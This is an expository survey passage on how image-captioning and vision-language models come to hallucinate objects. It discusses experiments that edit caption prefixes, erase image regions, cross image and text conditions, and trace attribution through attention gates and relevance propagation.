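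The effect of replacing a word can also be compared with its effect on correctly named objects. If replacing "kitchen" halves the probability of "sink" whether or not the image contains a sink, the model relies on the word equally in both cases, and "kitchen" alone doesn't explain why the model names a sink that isn't there. A larger effect when the sink is absent would suggest that those errors depend more on the text.

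*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* makes this kind of comparison between models rather than prefixes. It scores the same 500 captions with a model before and after additional training. The captions contain 3,177 correct and 534 hallucinated object mentions, and the comparison checks whether training lowered the probability of the hallucinated objects more than that of the correct ones.

Even with these controls, a negative result can mislead. "Stove" suggests a kitchen almost as clearly as "kitchen" does, so removing either word might have little effect while removing both has a large one.

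### Blocking a hallucinated word

In an early experiment of this kind, Rohrbach and colleagues changed a hallucinated word and looked at what came next. They stopped the captioner TopDown from naming MSCOCO objects absent from the image by setting the log probability of those words very low. Both the original and modified versions used greedy decoding, so their captions were identical until the original produced a hallucinated word. The words after it differed 47.3 per cent of the time.

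The image and the network were the same, so blocking the word must have caused the difference. Rohrbach and colleagues observed that one hallucination may lead to another. For example, a false "cat" may lead to a false "chair", or a false "dog" to a false "frisbee". Shen and colleagues later also found that hallucinated objects often appear in common pairs.

A wrong word can also lead a model to mention something that is in the image. In one of Rohrbach and colleagues' examples, the original caption was "A cat laying on the ground with a frisbee". The animal was not a cat, but the image did contain a frisbee. When "cat" was blocked, the model wrote "A black and white animal laying on the ground", omitting the frisbee. The word "cat" seems to have helped the model name the frisbee, or at least led to a sentence that could include it.

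The 47.3 per cent figure is hard to interpret on its own because the researchers included no control in which they blocked a correct word. Replacing any noun might change the rest of a caption about as often. Many hallucinated objects also come near the end of the caption, where few words are left to change.

Another problem is that the restriction applied to the whole caption. If the original version wrote a false "cat" and then a false "chair", the modified version could not have written "chair" either, whether or not "cat" had led to it. So the fact that the second error disappeared doesn't prove that the first one caused it. A cleaner test would block only the first hallucinated word and then let the model continue freely.

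### Text that adds no objects

The prefix can influence later objects without naming any. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, took 120 images for which the first sentence of LLaVA-1.5's description contained no hallucinated object. They added one of two passages after this sentence and let the model continue. One passage was deliberately empty and said that the description continued "in an ordinary manner". The other called the scene bright, colourful and richly detailed, and mentioned red, blue, green and yellow tones. For each image, the researchers cut both continuations to the same length before counting objects:

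| Added passage | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated objects | CHAIR-I (%) | CHAIR-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 135 | 32 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| Descriptive | 195 | 47 | 24.1 | 31.7 |

After the descriptive passage, more of the continuations contained a hallucination, but each object mentioned was no more likely to be hallucinated. The model mentioned 44 per cent more objects, so the passage seems to have affected how much it listed rather than how well it used the image. A researcher who looked only at CHAIR-S, the share of continuations with a hallucination, would probably have wrongly concluded that the model was using the image less well.

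The neutral passage may not have been entirely neutral, because it contained the statement that the text was not adding "specific details, or new visual information", and a model that continues in the same style will name fewer objects. The descriptive passage ended with a similar but weaker remark. The four colours may also have been wrong for some of the pictures. These problems make it uncertain how much of the difference came from the descriptive words.

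Chen, Li and colleagues also had the ordinary model continue openings that four other decoding methods had produced for the same images. The hallucination rate in the continuations was 21.3 per cent after the model's own openings and between 22.5 and 23.3 per cent after the others. The openings from the other methods are more natural than the constructed passages, and their effect was much smaller.

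Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether the content of earlier text matters or only its length. For objects mentioned in the fifth or later sentences of captions, they either removed all the preceding sentences or replaced them with text unrelated to the image. Removing the sentences made the object words less probable on average. The researchers attributed about 46 per cent of this change to the words' earlier position in the caption, which leaves roughly half for the lost content. The average includes both correct and hallucinated objects, so it measures how captions depend on earlier text in general, not what causes errors.

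### When the obvious objects have already been described

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, asked whether length itself causes the rise in hallucinations towards the end of a description. They tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, and measured each object's relative position as a fraction of the response's length, so an object at word 80 of a 100-word description has a relative position of 0.8.

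One experiment changed the context in two ways, using 50 images. In one condition, the prompt included two additional true sentences about the image and asked the model for other details. In the other, the text stayed the same and the image was cropped to a central square with about a third of the original area. The objects in the cropped images were relabelled so that the model wasn't penalised for the new borders. Hallucinations came earlier in both conditions.

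In a follow-up, Zheng and colleagues put zero, one or two true sentences into the prompt. Every prompt had four sentences in total, so the amount of text was roughly constant. Hallucinations came earlier as the prompt revealed more about the image.

Zheng and colleagues explain these results by what they call coherence (a good description doesn't repeat itself) and completeness (it covers the scene fully). Once the description has covered the objects that the model recognises easily, the model has to stop or move on to things it recognises with less confidence. True sentences in the prompt already cover some of the easy objects, and cropping removes some from view, so the model reaches the uncertain ones sooner.

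The instruction also changed, from describing the image in detail when the prompt had no added sentences to describing "any other details" when it did. This change alone could have led the model to skip the main objects, as when Chen, Yang and colleagues asked for the least obvious things first. Hallucinations still came earlier with two added sentences than with one, and this comparison is less affected because the model had to describe other details in both cases.

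Hallucinations can appear earlier in a description without increasing in number. Suppose a 100-word description covers the main objects in its first 30 words and contains one hallucination, at word 80. If the prompt has already covered the main objects and the model leaves those 30 words out, the same hallucination comes at word 50 of 70, and its relative position falls from 0.80 to 0.71. The experiments therefore support the idea that models describe uncertain objects after the easy ones, but they don't establish that true descriptions in the prompt cause new hallucinations.

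Zheng and colleagues used the same idea to provoke errors. When a description was finished, they replaced the marker that ends the text with the words "There is also", so the model had to name one more thing. Like "to" in "running to the", these words require a noun after them, whether or not anything is left to describe. They expected the objects named this way to be hallucinated more often than others and used them as reference points for detecting errors elsewhere in the description.

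### The same hallucination under different prompts

If hallucinations came mainly from the exact wording of the text, a different prompt should often produce different ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this by giving each model five prompts for the same image and counting how many of the five responses contained each hallucinated object. With $n_k$ for the number of objects that appeared in exactly *k* responses, they calculated the share:

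$$R(k) = \frac{k\,n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} j\,n_j}$$

Averaged over the three models, about 30 per cent of hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in only one response, and about 70 per cent were of objects that recurred. An object counts once for every response that contains it, so these figures don't give the share of different objects that recurred. For example, if six objects appear in one response each, two in three responses and two in four, the six one-off objects account for 30 per cent of the 20 mentions but 60 per cent of the different objects.

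A hallucination that recurs across the five runs points to the image, because the runs share the image but differ in their prompts and in the text the model wrote before the hallucination. If a false "sink" appears after several different prefixes, no single word can be necessary for it. The cupboards in the picture, or a shape that looks like a sink, would explain why it recurs.

But the text was not completely different each time. Five descriptions of one kitchen will probably all contain the word "kitchen", which may be enough to prompt "sink" in each. The model's general tendencies also stay the same, so if it often adds a person or a chair to indoor scenes, those objects will recur whatever the details of the picture.

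Comparing captions of different images would help identify the cause. If "sink" appears often in captions of one kitchen without a sink but seldom in captions of others, something specific to that picture is the likely cause. If it appears equally often for all of them, the cause could be either the general look of a kitchen or the word "kitchen" in the prefix. To separate these two, the researcher would have to keep "kitchen" out of the prefix.

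Labelling errors also increase recurrence. When annotators miss a real object, any mention of it counts as a hallucination, and a model that detects the object correctly will mention it under most prompts. Some of the most persistent "hallucinations" may therefore be correct.

### False statements earlier in a conversation

The effects are much larger when the earlier text makes a false claim and the model then has to answer a question about it. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked each of three models about something it had just described wrongly. On questions that the models could answer correctly without the description, more than 59 per cent of their answers agreed with the hallucination when the description was included. Zhong and colleagues call this snowballing.

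For the main experiment they used ChatGPT to write false descriptions for 4,973 questions about images, and inserted each description into the conversation as if the model had written it. Two control conditions used a true description or an unrelated question and answer instead. The image and the final question stayed the same, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Question only | After a true description | After unrelated text | After a false description |
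|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 71.2 | 89.3 | 65.4 | 15.0 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 59.9 | 86.1 | 54.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4V | 60.5 | not reported | not reported | 52.0 |

The unrelated text made little difference, so the fall in accuracy after a false description can't be due just to an extra turn in the conversation. The true descriptions raised accuracy well above the image-only level, which shows how readily these models take an answer from text that contains one. The false descriptions led LLaVA-1.5 to give the particular false answer they implied for 78 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without them, so they did more than confuse the model.

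GPT-4V was much less affected, and some of its responses corrected the false description. But it refused to answer about 12 per cent of the questions asked without a description, which lowered its score in that condition, so the fall of 8.5 points may understate the effect. All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the figures don't show how much false descriptions would affect current models.

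The experiment clearly shows that false text can override a picture the model can interpret. It is weaker evidence about ordinary captions, because the inserted description contained the answer to the question, while a caption prefix rarely states which object comes next. A model that accepts a claim from the conversation is also doing something different from one that writes "fork" because forks often go with broccoli. Relying on earlier statements is often reasonable, and a person who trusts their own previous description might make the same mistake.

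### Altering the captions used for training

Editing a prefix shows how a trained model uses word associations. Researchers can also weaken those associations before the model learns them. In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) replaced object words in the training captions, so that "a person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog". If captioners hallucinate because certain objects usually occur together, mixing up the combinations should reduce the errors.

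The method required a change to the captioners. Biten and colleagues gave them a list of object labels in addition to the visual features, and whenever they replaced an object in a caption, they replaced its label too. They chose the new object in one of three ways: at random, with a preference for rare combinations, or with a preference that they updated as the combinations became more even. The table gives CHAIR-S, in per cent, for two captioners:

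| Training | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original captioner | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Labels added, captions unchanged | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Labels added, random replacements | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Labels added, rare combinations preferred | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Labels added, preferences updated | 5.9 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the labels. For UpDown, the labels lowered CHAIR-S by 3.7 points, and the best altered captions lowered it by only another 0.5. The captions helped AoA somewhat more, by up to 0.9 points. This suggests that these captioners hallucinated largely because they lacked clear information about which objects were present, and that they relied less on common combinations once they had it.

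Even the extra half point for UpDown may not come from the new combinations. Biten and colleagues also removed adjectives from the altered captions, because "small black cat" makes little sense when "banana" replaces "cat". When they kept the adjectives, CHAIR-S was between 6.3 and 6.5 per cent, practically the same as with labels alone. They suspected that leftover adjectives had created new misleading associations, for example between "cute little" and "broccoli".

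The replacements also affected how the captioners used the image. The visual features still came from the original photograph, so when a caption and its labels mentioned a fork, the features still showed a person. In such training, the labels are a better guide to the caption than the pixels. To check what the captioners had learned, Biten and colleagues tested UpDown with the visual features set to zero, leaving only the labels. CHAIR-S was 35.8 per cent for the version trained on unchanged captions and 20.2 per cent for the version with updated preferences. With the visual features but no labels, the figures were 9.2 and 9.8 per cent.

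Training on the altered captions thus improved the captioner's use of the labels, but did not help it extract more information from the visual features. Weakening only the associations between words would require changing the photographs along with the captions.

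## Changing one object in the image, alone and together with the words

Removing a photograph of a kitchen takes away the sink, taps, cupboards and worktop. If the word "sink" then becomes less likely, something in the photograph supported it, but not necessarily the sink. To test whether the sink itself did, a researcher can erase only that object.

With *I⁻* for the picture after the object has gone, the groundedness of a word splits into two parts:

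$$\log_2 \frac{p(w \mid I, c)}{p(w \mid c)} = \log_2 \frac{p(w \mid I, c)}{p(w \mid I^{-}, c)} + \log_2 \frac{p(w \mid I^{-}, c)}{p(w \mid c)}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the object's own pixels, and the second is the effect of the rest of the picture, mainly the scene context. In an invented example, "sink" has a probability of 0.80 with the original photograph, 0.50 with the sink erased and 0.20 with no image. The word's groundedness is 2 bits, of which the sink contributes 0.7 and the kitchen around it 1.3. This model would still often write "sink" after the sink was erased.

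The split depends on the order of the steps. The same pixels might add far more than 0.7 bits in front of a bare wall, where nothing else suggests a sink.

A hallucinated object isn't in the picture, so it can't be erased. One option is to erase a suspected cue instead, such as the taps. Another is to start with pictures that do contain the object, remove it, and check whether the model still reports it. Ye-Bin and colleagues (2024) did this in a test called BEAF. According to *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), models often answered yes when asked whether the removed object was there.

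### Traces of the edit

Every way of editing a picture can leave something behind that affects the model:

| Edit | What the researcher does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Covers the object with a plain patch | The patch keeps the object's outline and looks unlike an ordinary photograph |
| Blurring | Makes the object or its surroundings indistinct | Large shapes and colours stay recognisable |
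| Inpainting | Has a program fill the gap with plausible background | Shadows and reflections may remain, or the program may draw the object again |
| Cutting out | Keeps the object and deletes the background | Objects without surroundings are unusual in photographs |
| Regenerating | Has an image model redraw the picture with one change | Other details may change too, and unusual combinations often fail |

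Image-generation models also have priors. When Vo and colleagues prompted one for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often produced the usual four.

For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had two people label each edited picture without knowing what it was supposed to show. The researchers kept a picture only if both people chose the intended answer and found no visible flaws. They kept 510 of 936 pictures, including 89 per cent of those of animals in unusual colours but only 36 per cent of those of animals with a changed number of legs. Pictures that pass such a check therefore show changes that an image model can draw well, and these may not be typical.

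To keep models from reacting to the style of generated pictures, Wang and colleagues had the same image model generate or redraw the unedited pictures too. Some difference remains because the edited pictures went through an extra round of changes. A useful additional control is to erase a patch of the same size elsewhere, such as a piece of the kitchen wall. If this makes "sink" less likely by the same amount as erasing the sink does, the drop comes more from the disturbance to the picture than from the missing sink.

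### Hiding the person behind a gender word

In *Women Also Snowboard*, an early masking experiment on image captioning, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) examined whether captioning models choose "man" or "woman" from the person's appearance or from the surroundings, such as a snowboard or a kitchen. They took the correct word from the human captions, so it reflects how annotators described a person's outward appearance.

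Gender words suit this question because they tend to come early in a caption. In "A man riding a snowboard", only "A" precedes "man", so the word "snowboard" cannot have prompted it, although the snowboard in the picture may have. A wrong "man" here must come from the picture or from how common "man" is in the training captions. Hendricks and colleagues used images that showed about three men for every woman.

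The researchers continued the training of Show and Tell with a second copy of each image, in which they filled the person's outline with the image's average pixel value. Wherever the human caption had a gender word, they added a penalty for this masked image *I′*:

$$\left|\,p(\text{woman} \mid I', c) - p(\text{man} \mid I', c)\,\right|$$

The Appearance Confusion Loss, applied to the masked images, is zero when the two gender words are equally likely, so a model that still favours "man" because of the snowboard is penalised. On the unmasked images, the Confident Loss divides the probability of the wrong gender word by that of the right one. Neither loss discourages "person".

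The table gives the percentage of captions with the wrong gender word, on a test set with the usual imbalance and on one with equal numbers of men and women:

| Training | Usual imbalance (%) | Equal numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| Appearance Confusion Loss only | 12.4 | 17.4 |
| Confident Loss only | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| Both | 7.0 | 8.1 |

Hiding the person did little on its own, and most of the improvement came from the Confident Loss. Adding the masked images to that loss lowered the error by another 2.0 points on the balanced set and 0.6 on the other. We would expect a larger gain on the balanced set if the masked images weakened the model's reliance on the surroundings or on the frequency of "man".

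Some of the improvement with both losses came from using neutral words more often. The share of women whom the model described as men fell from 34.1 to 13.0 per cent, while neutral words for women rose from 19.6 to 29.6 per cent. For men, neutral words rose from 20.7 to 36.4 per cent and correct gender words fell from 75.1 to 59.0 per cent. Neutral wording doesn't explain all of the improvement, because among captions of women that contained a gender word, the share with the wrong one fell from 42 to 18 per cent.

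Hendricks and colleagues also used local edits to test the trained models. They divided each picture into a 10 by 10 grid, blanked one cell at a time, and measured how much the probability of the gender word in a human caption fell. The most influential cell lay on the person in 42.8 per cent of cases after ordinary training and in 53.7 per cent with both losses, compared with 21.3 per cent for a cell chosen at random. So even the better model often depended most on something outside the person. But the test probably understates the person's influence, because a person who fills much of the picture covers many cells, and blanking one leaves the others visible.

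Another weakness is that the masked training images sometimes still contained evidence about gender, because a person-shaped patch can show the outline of long hair or a skirt.

### Captions put together from similar pictures

Captioners may match whole scenes, which would explain why surroundings influence captions so strongly. *End-to-end Image Captioning Exploits Multimodal Distributional Similarity* (Madhyastha, Wang and Specia, 2018) proposes that a captioner finds training images similar to the new one and builds its caption from theirs. If so, erasing a fork from a laid table would change the caption little, because the most similar training images would still show laid tables, most of them with forks.

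They did not edit pictures. They kept the language part of a captioner the same and trained it with different descriptions of the image as input:

| Image input | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.07 |
| Features from an image classifier (2,048 numbers) | 0.74 |
| The same features compressed to 80 numbers | 0.75 |
| Which of 80 object types are present | 0.75 |
| How many of each object type are present | 0.81 |
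| The same counts, scrambled | 0.80 |

(On the scale of the earlier figures for TopDown, 0.74 would be 74.) A list of object counts contains no colours, positions or actions, yet it led to better scores than the classifier's features. A captioner given only the counts "one person" and "one surfboard" has to get "riding a wave" from what usually goes with them.

The researchers made the scrambled version by giving each object type a fixed random vector of 120 numbers and adding up the vectors of the objects in the picture. 80 random vectors of this length are almost certainly linearly independent, so the linear layer at the captioner's input can recover the counts exactly. The good result, which the researchers found surprising, therefore adds little to the one for plain counts.

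The evidence for matching is indirect. Object counts are enough for a captioner to get a high CIDEr score, but a captioner given richer features may still use the other information in them. Madhyastha and colleagues also tested the captioner that uses classifier features on another collection, Flickr30k, where CIDEr fell to 0.29. They took this as a sign that captioners need familiar kinds of pictures, but the human captions in Flickr30k are also longer and more descriptive, which could lower the score even if the model identifies what is in the pictures correctly.

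Object counts would let us remove a single object more cleanly than most image edits do. Changing the count for "fork" from 1 to 0 leaves no patch, outline or shadow, so any probability the model still assigned to the word would have to come from the other objects, the prefix or the word's general frequency. Madhyastha and colleagues replaced the whole input rather than single entries, so they did not make this comparison.

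### Pictures that contradict expectation

Researchers can change a detail, instead of removing an object, so that the image conflicts with common knowledge, as in a picture of a three-legged chicken. A model that answers "two" when asked how many legs the chicken has is following the expectation rather than the image. The tests of this kind described here use questions, not captions.

Vo and colleagues asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count things such as the legs of animals and the stripes in logos. The models were always correct on unmodified pictures but were right only 17 per cent of the time on edited ones. In 76 per cent of their answers on edited pictures, they gave the count expected for the unmodified picture. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2 per cent.

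The backgrounds contributed a good deal. Removing them raised accuracy to 38 per cent and lowered the share of expected answers to 35 per cent. But some of the changes were hard to see, since people working under time limits scored between about 45 and 96 per cent.

An expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids of circles or tally marks that followed a regular pattern in every cell but one. Accuracy for the odd cell was 22 per cent, and over half of the wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. The researchers had invented these grids, so no training text could have described them.

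*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) has 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and one edited to change the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. The changes are easy for people to see. They answered 98.9 per cent of the questions correctly for the ordinary pictures and 97.5 per cent for the edited ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6 to 49.5 per cent, and in 77 per cent of their errors on edited pictures the models gave the usual number.

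The newest commercial models in the comparison did no better than the best open ones. Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9 to 47.5 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Luna was also behind Gemma-4-31B, which reached 64.6 per cent on the edited pictures. These figures do not show how the stronger models released since would perform.

Removing parts caused more errors than adding them. Models gave the usual number for 64 to 67 per cent of the pictures with parts removed and for 22 to 36 per cent of those with parts added. If the same holds for whole objects, a model will still name an erased fork more often than it will overlook an added one.

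Alzahrani and colleagues then replaced the animal's name in the question, for example changing "parrot" to "animal", and the results barely changed. The model therefore expected two legs because it recognised a parrot in the picture, not because it read the word "parrot". Like the cupboards that suggest a sink, the parrot is misleading visual evidence rather than a language prior. Words can add to the effect. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name into the edited pictures, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points.

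Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted to make the objects harder to recognize. Accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, perhaps because an unblurred leg or feather is enough to identify a bird. An instruction warning that some images had unrealistic counts raised accuracy by the same amount.

### Prior cues and grounding cues

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of a picture that favour each of two competing answers. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, the parts that identify the bird favour the answer "two", and the researchers call these prior cues. The legs favour "three", and the researchers call them grounding cues. They asked about the number of an animal's legs, its colour, the shape of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another, using 650 ordinary pictures and 510 edited ones.

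To find the cues, the researchers compared the network's internal vector for each visual token with its vectors for words. A token counts as a prior cue if the closest words include "peacock", and as a grounding cue if they include "leg" but not "peacock". In 200 pictures from the counting task, about 12 per cent of the visual tokens were prior cues and 8 per cent were grounding cues.

They then blocked the prior-cue tokens while the model was writing its answer. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen tokens that belonged to neither group. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-32B on ordinary and edited pictures together:

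| Task | No blocking (%) | Random tokens blocked (%) | Prior cues blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 32.1 | 28.2 | 46.3 |
| Colour | 80.3 | 83.8 | 95.3 |
| Shape | 86.4 | 79.2 | 92.6 |
| Direction | 73.2 | 70.0 | 79.3 |
| Relative position | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.2 |

Blocking the prior cues gave the best result of the three in every task. The same was true of Gemma-4-31B, whose counting accuracy rose from 40.9 to 58.8 per cent. The evidence is weaker for direction and relative position, where there is no single expected answer and the researchers used the object's identity as a stand-in for a prior cue.

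Accuracy on the edited pictures rose by more than the averages show. On ordinary pictures, where the expectation is right, blocking the prior cues lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 4.7 points for legs and 2.4 for colour. Together with the averages, these figures imply that accuracy on the edited pictures rose from about 3 to 32 per cent for legs and from 65 to 97 per cent for colour. For colour, at least, the model had the information it needed, but recognising the animal had kept it from answering correctly.

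This intervention changes less than masking pixels would, because the network has already processed the whole picture and the question when the blocking starts. By then, the positions of the question's words may contain the information that the bird is a peacock, so the prior cues may have had more influence than the table suggests.

Wang and colleagues also showed the models 16 other pictures with correct answers before asking the question. For the largest Qwen3-VL model, this raised accuracy by 27.2 points on edited pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the model how to answer, both kinds of picture should have shown similar gains, although ordinary pictures had less room for improvement. For the 32B model, examples with blank images lowered counting accuracy from 32.1 to 28.4 per cent, while complete examples raised it to 54.4 per cent. When the researchers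 hid the grounding cues (the legs), accuracy fell to 24.3 per cent, so the gain depended on the legs being visible.

### Crossing the object with the words

An edit to the image measures the object's effect after one particular prefix, and the effect may be different after another. A crossed design covers this by combining two versions of the image with two versions of the prefix. Here is an example with invented probabilities for "fork":

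| Picture | "A plate of food with broccoli and a" | "The photograph shows a" |
|---|---|---|
| Table with a fork | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Same table, fork erased | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The probability rises by 0.59 from the lowest cell to the highest. Adding the fork first raises it by 0.09 (from 0.01 to 0.10), and the suggestive prefix then adds 0.50. In the opposite order, the prefix adds 0.34 and the fork adds 0.25. Averaged over both orders, the fork contributes 0.17 and the prefix 0.42. These averages are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors.

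The same calculation in log-odds, using natural logarithms, gives a different picture:

| Scale | Total rise | Image | Prefix | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.42 | +0.16 |
| Log-odds | 5.00 | 1.71 | 3.29 | −1.37 |

The interaction is the effect of the fork after the suggestive prefix minus its effect after the neutral one. The fork raises the probability by 0.25 after the suggestive prefix and by 0.09 after the neutral one, so picture and words seem to reinforce each other. But it multiplies the odds by 2.8 after the suggestive prefix and by 11 after the neutral one, so they seem to partly substitute for each other. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ because a large multiple of very small odds is still a small probability.

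Averaged over the two orders, the image's share is similar on both scales, at 29 per cent in probability and 34 per cent in log-odds. The scales differ much more within each order. If the fork is added first, its share is 15 per cent in probability and 48 per cent in log-odds. If the prefix is added first, the fork's share is 42 per cent in probability and 20 per cent in log-odds. A statement that the image caused some percentage of a prediction therefore means little without the scale and the order.

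Probability is the better scale for showing how often the word would appear if the program sampled its words. Log-odds are better for the Bayesian account, in which independent pieces of evidence add up. On this scale, the negative interaction means that the fork and the prefix partly provide the same information.

The row without the fork is the most relevant to hallucination. When the picture shows the table without a fork, "fork" is 35 times as likely after the suggestive prefix as after the neutral one. This suggests that the wording causes the increase, but the laid table may also be necessary. Testing this would require a third picture, such as a meal that people eat with chopsticks.

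Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, carried out a crossed experiment with questions. They placed familiar objects on white backgrounds and changed their colour within the outline, keeping texture and shading, to produce pictures such as a blue strawberry. For each picture they asked either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" They report accuracy, but for a blue strawberry the correct answer depends on the question. The table converts their figures into the percentage of answers that gave the usual colour:

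| Model | Usual picture, "this" | Usual picture, "most" | Edited picture, "this" | Edited picture, "most" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1 | 84.2 | at most 18.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 87.1 | at most 16.4 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 84.5 | at most 17.4 | 43.3 |

The wording made a difference of about 2 points with the usual picture and at least 19 points with the edited one. An experiment with only usual pictures would have found almost no effect of wording.

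In these colour tests, the models often followed the picture over common knowledge, even when the question asked about strawberries in general. In the counting tests, they often did the opposite. This is probably because the colour is easier to see. It covers the whole object, and the white background removes the scene context, while an extra leg is a small part of a familiar animal. Neither result establishes which source models rely on more when writing captions, where a small object in a busy scene is probably more like the extra leg than the strawberry's colour.

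Wang and colleagues instead put a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the counting question, which lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 33.0 to 28.9 per cent. A language prior could explain only part of this drop, because the model had been right on only about 4 per cent of the edited pictures without the sentence. Those pictures can account for at most 2.3 of the 4.1 points. The rest must come from ordinary pictures, for which the sentence gave the right answer. The whole drop amounts to about eight pictures out of 200, so it may be due to chance.

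A crossed experiment would start with captions that correctly name an object. The researcher would erase the object, pair the original and edited pictures with each of the two caption prefixes, and use teacher forcing to measure the probability of the object's name in all four cases. Publishing these probabilities, along with those for a control patch erased elsewhere, would let readers calculate the shares due to the picture and the words on whichever scale they need.

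## Tracing image and language inside the model

Editing the picture or the prefix shows which changes alter a word, but not what happens in the network between the input and the word. To find that out, researchers have to inspect the network's internal values. They can measure how much a caption model draws on its image features when it writes "fork", or check whether its internal values encoded the color red when it calls a red traffic light green.

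### A gate between image and text

One early captioner included such a measure in its design. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, pointed out that attention models had to attend to the image for every word, even for "the" and "of". Some words for visible things are also easy to predict from the text, such as "sign" after "behind a red stop" or "phone" after "talking on a cell". Lu and colleagues therefore added a visual sentinel, a vector that summarises what the LSTM holds in memory. At each word, the model divides its attention between the regions of the image and the sentinel:

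$$c_t = (1-\beta_t)\sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\, v_k + \beta_t\, s_t$$

Here $v_k$ is the feature vector of region *k*, $\alpha_{t,k}$ is that region's share of the attention within the image, and $s_t$ is the sentinel. The gate $\beta_t$ ranges from 0, where the mixture contains only image regions, to 1, where it contains only the sentinel. The model learns the gate along with everything else during caption training.

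The sentinel is not purely linguistic, so the gate does not directly measure how much each word depends on language. *Explain and Improve* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the LSTM receives an average of all the image features at every word. The sentinel comes from that LSTM, so the image can affect a word even when the gate is at 1. Training also rewards only the right next word, so it does not penalize a gate value that misrepresents the role of the image as long as the word is right.

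Like groundedness, the gate misses visual information that arrived through an earlier word. In "a red stop sign", the picture probably led the model to write "stop", which then made "sign" nearly certain.

### Relevance scores for pixels and earlier words

Sun and colleagues wanted a method that gives separate scores to the image and to the preceding words. They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score the network gave the chosen word and works backwards. At each layer, every unit passes its relevance on to its inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed:

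$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \, \frac{y_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j}$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit *j*, $y_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of input *i*, and $z_j$ is the sum of all the contributions. A small constant keeps the denominator from reaching zero. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 3 has two inputs, which contribute 4 and −1. The first then receives a relevance of 4 and the second −1. At the end, every pixel and every earlier word has a score, positive if it supported the chosen word and negative if it counted against it.

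As a simplification, Sun and colleagues treated the attention weights as fixed and passed no relevance through the calculation that produced them. If the words "a red stop" led the model to attend to the sign in the picture, the sign's pixels receive the relevance, and the words receive none for directing attention there. The method may therefore attribute some of the influence of language to the image.

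To check whether the scores identify information that the model uses, the researchers removed the inputs that scored highest. In one test, they deleted the three earlier words with the highest relevance and measured the target word's probability by teacher forcing. The probability fell more often, and further, than when they deleted three random words. In another test, they covered the 20 image patches with the highest relevance and generated a new caption. The object word disappeared more often than when they chose the patches by attention.

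Some of the drop may be due to grammar, as with other deletions from the prefix. Sun and colleagues suggest that "field" might depend on "sitting", "in" and "a", words that require a noun but not "field" in particular.

The researchers also compared correct and hallucinated object words from a captioner with a sentinel, trained on Flickr30k. The 20 most frequent object words had 1,027 correct mentions and 715 hallucinated ones. The researchers summarised each word's pixel scores by their 5th percentile, which is low when some pixels count strongly against the word. A random correct word had a higher value than a random hallucinated one about 60 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.602, where 0.5 is chance). The sentinel gate did about as well, with an AUC of 0.601, and the best result for attention weights was 0.560.

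These differences are small, and the 5th percentile was the best of four summaries the researchers tried. When they used the highest pixel score instead, relevance propagation reached only 0.517.

Individual examples look clearer than the averages. In five of the six hallucinations that Sun and colleagues illustrate, most of the relevant pixels counted against the hallucinated word, which suggests that the word came mainly from the text. In the sixth, the model described a man holding a banana when he was actually holding a yellow frisbee, and the frisbee's pixels supported the word "banana".

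The banana example helps explain why the relevance scores separate correct from hallucinated words so poorly, since even a hallucinated word can have visual support. The scores might therefore indicate a word's source better than its correctness. Testing this would require hallucinations whose source is known from other evidence, such as edits to the image and prefix.

Sun and colleagues also used the scores in training. They increased the features that supported each word, reduced those that opposed it, and trained the captioner on the resulting predictions. The precision of frequent object words rose in all eight comparisons on Flickr30k but in only five of eight on MSCOCO. They adjusted the image and LSTM features in the same way, so the gains don't show that the captioners relied less on language.

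### From heatmaps to interventions

An attention heatmap that highlights the right object is weak evidence that the object caused the word in the caption. An attention weight describes how much of one position's vector goes into a mixture, but later layers may not use that contribution or may cancel it. Visual tokens in a transformer can also exchange information, so a token from the kitchen wall may contain information about the sink.

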